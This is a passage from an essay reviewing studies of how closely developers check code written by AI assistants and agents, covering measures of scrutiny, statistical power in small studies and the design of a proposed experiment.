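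In the smaller study, with 21 students, one student asked ChatGPT about checking passwords. ChatGPT recommended a secure way to store them, in between several suggestions about making the page work. The student adopted everything except the security advice, and later said they would have stored the password securely if it had been a task at a company.

Yardim and colleagues also report that, in the group given both instructions, developers who used AI wrote more secure code than those who did not. This is weak evidence in favour of AI, because each developer chose whether to follow the instruction to use it. Six of the seven who did not use AI also stored the password as plain text, so they may simply have ignored their instructions.

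A vaguer reminder about security seems to help less. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers did programming tasks with and without Copilot, knowing that the researchers would evaluate security. Only a few explicitly considered security when using Copilot, and many did not realise that their finished code was insecure. Copilot helped them write working code, especially on the more complex tasks, but gave limited help with security. It sometimes improved the code when they asked it about security.

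The two results are compatible if an instruction works partly by naming the risk. "Please ensure that the user password is stored securely" gives the developer something to look up and something to ask the AI. Developers who know only that someone will judge security still have to work out which line might be dangerous. The cost-benefit view can explain why higher stakes make people willing to check, but they also need to know what to look for. A manager might get better checking of the booking system by asking what happens when one booking falls inside another than by reminding everyone that mistakes are expensive.

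### After the agent fails

A visible failure also serves as a warning. Several participants in the agent experiment said that an obvious error had made them check later tasks more carefully. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after an obvious error, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people alert and that a single success may be enough to undo this alertness. Their explanation fits the cost-benefit view well, because a failure makes the next fault seem more likely, so checks seem more worthwhile until the agent gets something right. The effect would be harder to explain through attention, since an error message doesn't give people more of it.

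But a warning that wears off doesn't fully explain these results. Participants caught about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. If the effect had merely faded, they should have returned to about that rate, but after a correct task they caught one in 11, which is far lower. The other result, 12 out of 24, is only a little above 39%. Most of the contrast therefore comes from the low result after a correct task, and that result comes from six people. The difference remained significant when the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they call it suggestive.

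More data support the improvement between the two halves of the experiment. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects before this feedback and 18 of 35 after it. They did extra checking about as often as before (in about 92% of cases before the feedback and 91% after), but they recognised the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%, and more of their checks seem to have been relevant. One participant said the feedback had made them suspect "a trap in the questions".

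Practice may account for some of this, because every participant got the feedback and there was no comparison group without it. People who suspect a trap in an experiment also have a good reason to look for one, which a developer at work may not have. Even so, unlike a passing test, the feedback revealed faults in code that participants had thought was finished.

Ordinary work seldom provides such feedback in time. A developer who approves `merge_bookings` may not learn for three weeks that it shows an occupied meeting room as free. If a model's code is wrong once in 50 tasks and one success is enough to make people relax, they will lose the caution they learned from one defect long before the next silent one.

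## How scrutiny is measured, and what small samples can show

Much of scrutiny is reading and thinking, which leave few traces, so researchers measure related behavior, such as how often developers accept generated code or how long they look at it. Each measure can make a careless developer look careful, or the reverse.

| Measure | What it captures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | How often developers take a suggestion | It rises when the code gets better, and developers may check after accepting |
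| Retained code | How much generated code stays in the project | Careful approval and blind approval leave the same code behind |
| Time spent | How long developers work on code or look at it | Confusion and repairs also take time |
| Gaze | Where the eyes rest and for how long | People can look straight at a fault without recognising it |
| Body signals | Effort or arousal, from heart rate, sweat or brain waves | The effort may go into writing code or struggling with the tool |
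| Self-report | What developers believe they do | People misremember, and the wording of a question changes the answer |
| Recall | How well developers know their code afterwards | Someone can test code well without remembering how it works |
| Planted faults | Whether checking finds a known fault | The result depends heavily on which faults the researchers choose |

Planted faults are the most direct measure of scrutiny, because the purpose of checking code is to find what is wrong with it. The other measures are most useful for explaining why someone missed a fault. For example, eye tracking can show whether a reviewer who missed a fault on the seventh line of `merge_bookings` never looked at that line, or looked at it for ten seconds without recognising the fault.

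### Acceptance depends on habit

Companies can record acceptance automatically, so they have a lot of data on it. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 66,000 suggestions that an assistant at a large technology company had shown to 113 developers over six months. Developers were more likely to accept a suggestion if they had accepted a large share of earlier ones, or if a large share had been accepted in the same project. The length of the suggestion, its similarity to the code before it and the time of day made no significant difference.

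The researchers then trained a small neural network to predict whether a developer would accept each suggestion, before the developer saw it. The network was right 97.3% of the time. The reported error rates imply that developers accepted only about 10% of the suggestions in the test, so always predicting rejection would have been right about 90% of the time. The network was still right 92.2% of the time when the test contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions.

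Developers who accept suggestions at a steady rate may be accepting code out of habit, without reading it, or they may be reading every suggestion and doing work that suits the tool. Acceptance was also higher in older versions of the code editor. The company attributes this to the model having fallen behind newer software libraries. A team's acceptance rate could therefore drop after an update without anyone reading more closely.

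### Code that developers keep

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions of real work with coding agents from developers who had installed a logging tool and made the logs public. Of the code the agents wrote, 59.4% ended up in the developers' saved changes. The figure was 65.0% in "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote at least 99% of the code that the developer saved. The researchers point out that the higher figure could mean the code suited the task better or that developers scrutinised it less.

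An automatic scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded changes, compared with 0.15 when developers and agents wrote the code together and 0.12 when developers wrote all of it. This is consistent with vibe coders checking less, but they may also be less experienced or work on different kinds of software.

Baumann and colleagues also counted how often developers interrupted the agent, corrected it or reported a failure. In sessions with Claude Code, developers did so in about half of all turns, and the rate was similar whether or not the agent wrote all the code. Developers who leave all the coding to the agent are evidently not passive. But this count is an imperfect measure of how closely they check the code, because a developer can report that a button does nothing without reading any code, or read a change closely and raise no objection because it is correct.

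### Clicks, pauses and questions

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of over-reliance in how people use a computer. They had 77 people rank items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarise an article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. Participants worked with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to give false information. The researchers measured over-reliance by how much of the false information ended up in the summaries and travel plans, and by how much worse people ranked the items with the chatbot than without it.

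A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and copying, and software grouped similar stretches of activity. When planning the trip, people who over-relied typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. More careful people copied and pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text afterwards.

Time is a poor measure of scrutiny. In the ranking task, nine people who over-relied on the chatbot paused for a long time before typing to it. Their questions included a good objection, "But there is no air on the moon?", but they then tended to accept the chatbot's answer, and one said it had convinced them. A researcher who counted pauses or questions as scrutiny would have rated these people as careful.

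The patterns are tentative. The software found 154 groups of similar activity, and the researchers kept 54 that seemed stable. Of these, 18 had clearly high or low over-reliance. A group counted as stable if its over-reliance scores did not differ significantly between two parts of the data and the scores in one part predicted those in the other. Small samples pass the first test easily because they rarely show significant differences. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a reliable detector, and that the 15-minute limit on each task may have caused some of the hurried behaviour. None of the tasks involved programming, where someone may paste a long block of code and then test it thoroughly.

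### Tick-box answers and open answers

*Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* surveyed 119 software practitioners and shows how much self-reports depend on the question. For most of the ten items about addiction-like behaviour, such as feeling restless without a language model, more than half of respondents ticked "often" or "very often". But when they described in their own words how a day without these tools would affect their work, only a few mentioned feelings such as annoyance. Forty-five said they would be slower or less efficient, and 35 said it would make little or no difference.

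Some of the questions were also hard to answer. One was how often people had "ignored coworkers or meetings and trusted LLMs to complete your work tasks". A developer who skips meetings but checks every line has no good way to answer that. Another was whether people would be comfortable using generated code in production without human review. Most said no, but someone who is uncomfortable with unreviewed code may still ship it under time pressure.

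A larger survey would not solve these problems. The 119 respondents came mainly from a website that recruits people for studies, and the paper doesn't treat its percentages as estimates for software engineers in general. The usual margin of error, about 9 percentage points for a result of 50% with 119 people, assumes a random sample.

### Finishing a task without understanding it

In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026) had 21 students add user registration to an online shop with about 250 files. Eleven could use ChatGPT, and the other ten could only search the web. Everyone then had to add a login function with no outside help. After each task, the students sketched how the system fitted together and answered questions about it.

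Six of the 11 students with ChatGPT finished the first task, compared with four of the ten without it. Their average comprehension scores were 0.59 and 0.62 out of 1. The groups were too small to show whether students with ChatGPT understood less or more. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.25 lower with ChatGPT to 0.19 higher.

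The researchers then classified three students as "self-sufficient", ten as "understanding-gated" (they understood and planned the change themselves but needed help to carry it out), and eight as "AI-steered". The AI-steered students scored 0.36 for comprehension, about half the others' score. Yet four of the five AI-steered students who had ChatGPT finished the first task, compared with only three of the ten understanding-gated students. Ranking these two groups by task success would therefore have put the group with less understanding first.

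The comprehension gap between the types is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers used the comprehension results to sort the students, so the types were almost bound to differ. Alakmeh and colleagues also report that all four AI-steered students who finished the first task failed the second. But seven of the ten students who finished the first task failed the second, so four picked at random from those ten would all have failed about one time in six.

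### Why planted faults need correct code beside them

Suppose two reviewers each see ten faulty changes and ten correct ones. The first objects to eight of the faulty changes and six of the correct ones, while the second objects to six of the faulty changes and one of the correct ones. The first catches more faults, but partly by objecting to most changes, faulty or not. The second is much better at telling good code from bad, yet a study that used only faulty code would rank the first reviewer higher.

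Researchers usually plant faults far more often than a good model makes them, so catch rates in experiments could be higher than in ordinary work.

### What 20 people per group can detect

Suppose developers spend an average of 20 minutes checking a change. The standard deviation, which measures how much they differ, is 10 minutes, so roughly two-thirds of them take between 10 and 30 minutes. Suppose also that a deadline cuts checking time by 5 minutes, or 0.5 standard deviations.

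A researcher compares 20 developers who have a deadline with 20 who don't. Even if the deadline had no effect, the two averages would differ a little by chance. The typical size of that chance difference is called the standard error:

standard deviation × √(2 / people per group) = 10 × √(2/20) ≈ 3.2 minutes

With groups of this size, a result is significant at the usual 5% level only if the observed difference is at least 2.02 times the standard error, or 6.4 minutes. The true difference is 5 minutes, so the experiment detects it only when chance raises the observed difference to at least 6.4 minutes, which happens about 34% of the time. The chance of detecting an effect of a given size is called statistical power, and researchers usually aim for 80%.

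| People per group | Smallest significant difference | True difference needed for 80% power | Power if the true difference is 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.4 min | 13.2 min | 19% |
| 20 | 6.4 min | 9.1 min | 34% |
| 64 | 3.5 min | 5.0 min | 80% |
| 100 | 2.8 min | 4.0 min | 94% |

If the standard deviation is ten minutes, dividing a difference in minutes by ten expresses it in standard deviations, so it can be compared with results from studies that measure different things. With 20 people per group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large.

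Low power also makes significant results misleading. In the example, every significant reduction is at least 6.4 minutes and the average one is about 8.5, although the true reduction is 5. If journals publish only the significant results, readers will think that deadlines matter far more than they do. A second team that expects a reduction of 8.5 minutes will plan for about 23 people per group and have less than a 40% chance of detecting the effect. If that team finds no significant effect, people may conclude that the effect isn't real.

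Low statistical power is a long-standing problem in software engineering research. *Evolution of statistical analysis in empirical software engineering research* (2017) cites a review by Dybå and colleagues of 103 papers on controlled experiments from 1993–2002, which found that the experiments' power fell "substantially below accepted norms". The 2017 paper found little sign that researchers were calculating power, and those who did had waited until after the experiment, when it was too late to recruit more people. Power calculated from the observed effect also adds nothing to the *p*-value, since a result with *p* = 0.05 always has a calculated power of about 50%. *Bad Smells in Software Analytics Papers* (2018) calls underpowered studies the greatest threat to building reliable knowledge in the field, and warns that looking for small *p*-values doesn't solve the problem.

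### Four out of four

None of the four engineers in the Cline study could say how many functions their script had, but with a sample this small, most engineers who use an agent might still know the answer. The 95% interval for the share who would fail the question runs from about 40% to 100%. If only 40% would fail, the chance of picking four who all did would be 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, which is close to the 2.5% cutoff that sets the interval's lower limit. Even this interval assumes that the four were a random sample, and they all worked for one company.

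### The time-limit study again

Padmakumar and colleagues gave freelancers either one hour or four, with 20 people in each group. The groups' average offloading scores differed by 0.143, or about 0.78 standard deviations. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.03 to 0.26, so the effect of the time limit may be very small or nearly twice as large as reported.

The results don't show that the offloading score is more sensitive than older measures, although the researchers conclude that it is. They reason that the groups differed significantly in the score (*p* = 0.018) but not in the share of code traced to AI (*p* = 0.072). If *p* = 0.072 is right, however, the groups' shares of AI code differed by about 0.58 standard deviations, in the same direction as their offloading scores and by not much less.

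To show that one measure is better, the researchers would have to test the difference between them, for instance by putting both on the same scale and checking whether the time limit changed one more than the other. The difference here is about 0.2 standard deviations, which could easily be chance, because its standard error would be about 0.3 if the two measures were only moderately correlated.

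There is also a discrepancy in the figures. The paper reports how strongly each measure correlates with the time limit, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For 40 people in two equal groups, the correlation *r* determines the test statistic and therefore the *p*-value:

*t* = *r* × √38 / √(1 − *r*²)

For the offloading score, *r* = 0.37 gives *t* ≈ 2.5 and *p* ≈ 0.02, which matches the reported value. For the share of AI code, *r* = 0.17 gives *t* ≈ 1.1 and *p* ≈ 0.29, but the reported value is 0.072, which would need a correlation of about 0.29. One figure may be a mistake, or the two may come from different versions of the measure, which the researchers calculated in a stricter and a looser way. The discrepancy matters because a correlation of 0.17 would make the offloading score look considerably better than the share of AI code.

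The correlation between offloading and recall needs even more caution. For all 40 developers it was −0.145, with a 95% interval from about −0.44 to +0.17, so these data are consistent with no relationship between the two. It reached −0.440 only when the analysis excluded the 11 heavy users who still knew their programs well.

Leaving out such people will make almost any correlation more negative. If two unrelated measures are each spread evenly from 0 to 1, removing everyone who scores above 0.5 on both excludes a quarter of the people and leaves a correlation of −0.36 among the rest. Much of the −0.440 could therefore come from the exclusion. The two reported correlations may also use different measures of recall. The first seems to come from a pass-or-fail version, the second from the average score.

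Heavy use may still do less harm when people are learning from the tool. To test this, researchers could ask a new group beforehand which features they don't know how to build, and predict that heavy use will affect recall less for those features.

### Getting more from each participant

The simplest improvement is a crossover design, in which everyone works both with and without the deadline. Each person is compared with themselves, so consistent differences in speed between people matter less. If people's checking times in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.5, 34 people are enough for 80% power to detect a 5-minute effect, instead of 128 split between two separate groups. However, the first condition can affect how people behave in the second. People in the alien-medicine experiments kept hurrying after the timer was removed, which would hide some of the effect in a crossover study.

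Giving each person several tasks also helps, because one unlucky task then counts for less. But ten results from one developer are less informative than one result from each of ten developers. The same applies to logs. The 66,000 suggestions that Jiang and colleagues analysed went to only 113 people. If any two decisions by the same developer have a correlation of just 0.1, the 66,000 suggestions give an estimate of the average acceptance rate about as precise as 1,100 independent ones would.

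Mixed models take this into account. A simple one for planted faults would be:

log-odds of catching the fault = baseline + effect of the deadline + developer + fault

The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of catching the fault to the chance of missing it. The last two terms account for differences in developers' skill and in how hard the faults are to find, so that a skilled group or an easy set of faults doesn't look like an effect of the deadline.

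Bayesian analyses start with a range of plausible effects and narrow it as data come in. They are useful for small studies because they show how much uncertainty remains, but they can't make up for a lack of data. For the four engineers in the Cline study, an analysis that started by treating every possible share as equally likely would still give a range from about 48% to over 99%.

Researchers can also preregister a study by publishing the planned analysis and the rules for excluding people before they see the data. Readers would then know whether an exclusion like that of the 11 developers was planned or decided afterward. Teams can also pool their data, as long as they include the unsuccessful experiments. If five teams each run the same experiment with 20 people per group, together they have 94% power to detect an effect that each would probably miss alone.

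Logs such as SWE-chat cover real projects over many months, which no laboratory study does. In these logs, vibe coding rose from under 20% of sessions in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months, and Baumann and colleagues confirmed the upward trend with a mixed model. Researchers could use the same logs to compare a developer's sessions just before a release with that developer's other sessions, and count how much of the code from each needed repair later. However, developers who agree to publish their sessions may be unusually confident or careful, and the logs don't show how closely someone read a change before saving it.

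### What small studies can do

Small studies can still find large effects. If a deadline made developers stop testing almost entirely, 20 people per group would be plenty to show it.

Small studies are also good for finding out how something happens. A single participant who produces evidence of a defect and doesn't recognise it is enough to show that someone can run the right test and still miss the defect. Interviews with 12 people will probably turn up any fairly common habit. If one developer in five has it, the chance that at least one of the 12 does is 93%. But those interviews can't establish whether one developer in five has the habit or one in two, and researchers need that figure to decide which problem to tackle first.

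Researchers should be most careful when a small study finds no effect. The comprehension scores of 0.59 and 0.62, for example, came from groups of ten and eleven, which are so small that a large harm would often have gone undetected.

### A decisive experiment

A good test of whether difficulty and deadlines reduce checking would vary the two separately and count missed faults. Suppose 320 professional developers each review 24 changes from a coding agent, 12 easy and 12 hard. The hard changes have more interacting parts but are no longer than the easy ones. Half of the developers, chosen at random, get about 15 minutes per change, and the rest get half that time. Each developer works under only one time limit, so that habits formed while hurrying don't carry over to reviews with more time.

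The researchers plant a silent defect in four of the easy changes and four of the hard ones, so that the error rate is one in three at both levels and the comparison is fair. The defects come from a pool of 24, each with an easy and a hard version. For `merge_bookings`, the easy version could be the function on its own, while the hard version could have the rule about which bookings to join in one file and the faulty line in another.

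Faults may be harder to find in hard changes even for someone trying their best. Researchers should therefore tell a separate group that every change contains one fault and give them as long as they like to find it. If this group finds 80% of the faults in hard changes and the main group finds 50%, the 30-point gap is a better measure of missing scrutiny than the 50% alone. Nobody should get feedback before the end, because feedback seems to have improved checking in the experiment with the gym functions.

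Suppose developers with ample time catch about half of the faults, and the correlation between one developer's results on different faults is 0.2. If a deadline lowered the share of faults caught by ten percentage points more on hard changes than on easy ones, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting that difference with 160 people per group. It would have about a 90% chance of detecting an overall drop of ten points. Paying the 320 developers $60 an hour would cost about $86,000, roughly half of Gergely's estimate for porting Bun.

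The researchers should also record which lines developers open and which tests they run, and offer a larger bonus for some randomly chosen changes. If developers skip checks because checking doesn't seem worthwhile, the larger bonus will probably lead them to catch more faults. If they have run out of attention, it will probably help much less, and many will open the faulty lines without seeing what is wrong. If difficult work makes developers careful, they will probably run more tests on the hard changes than on the easy ones, even with only half the time.
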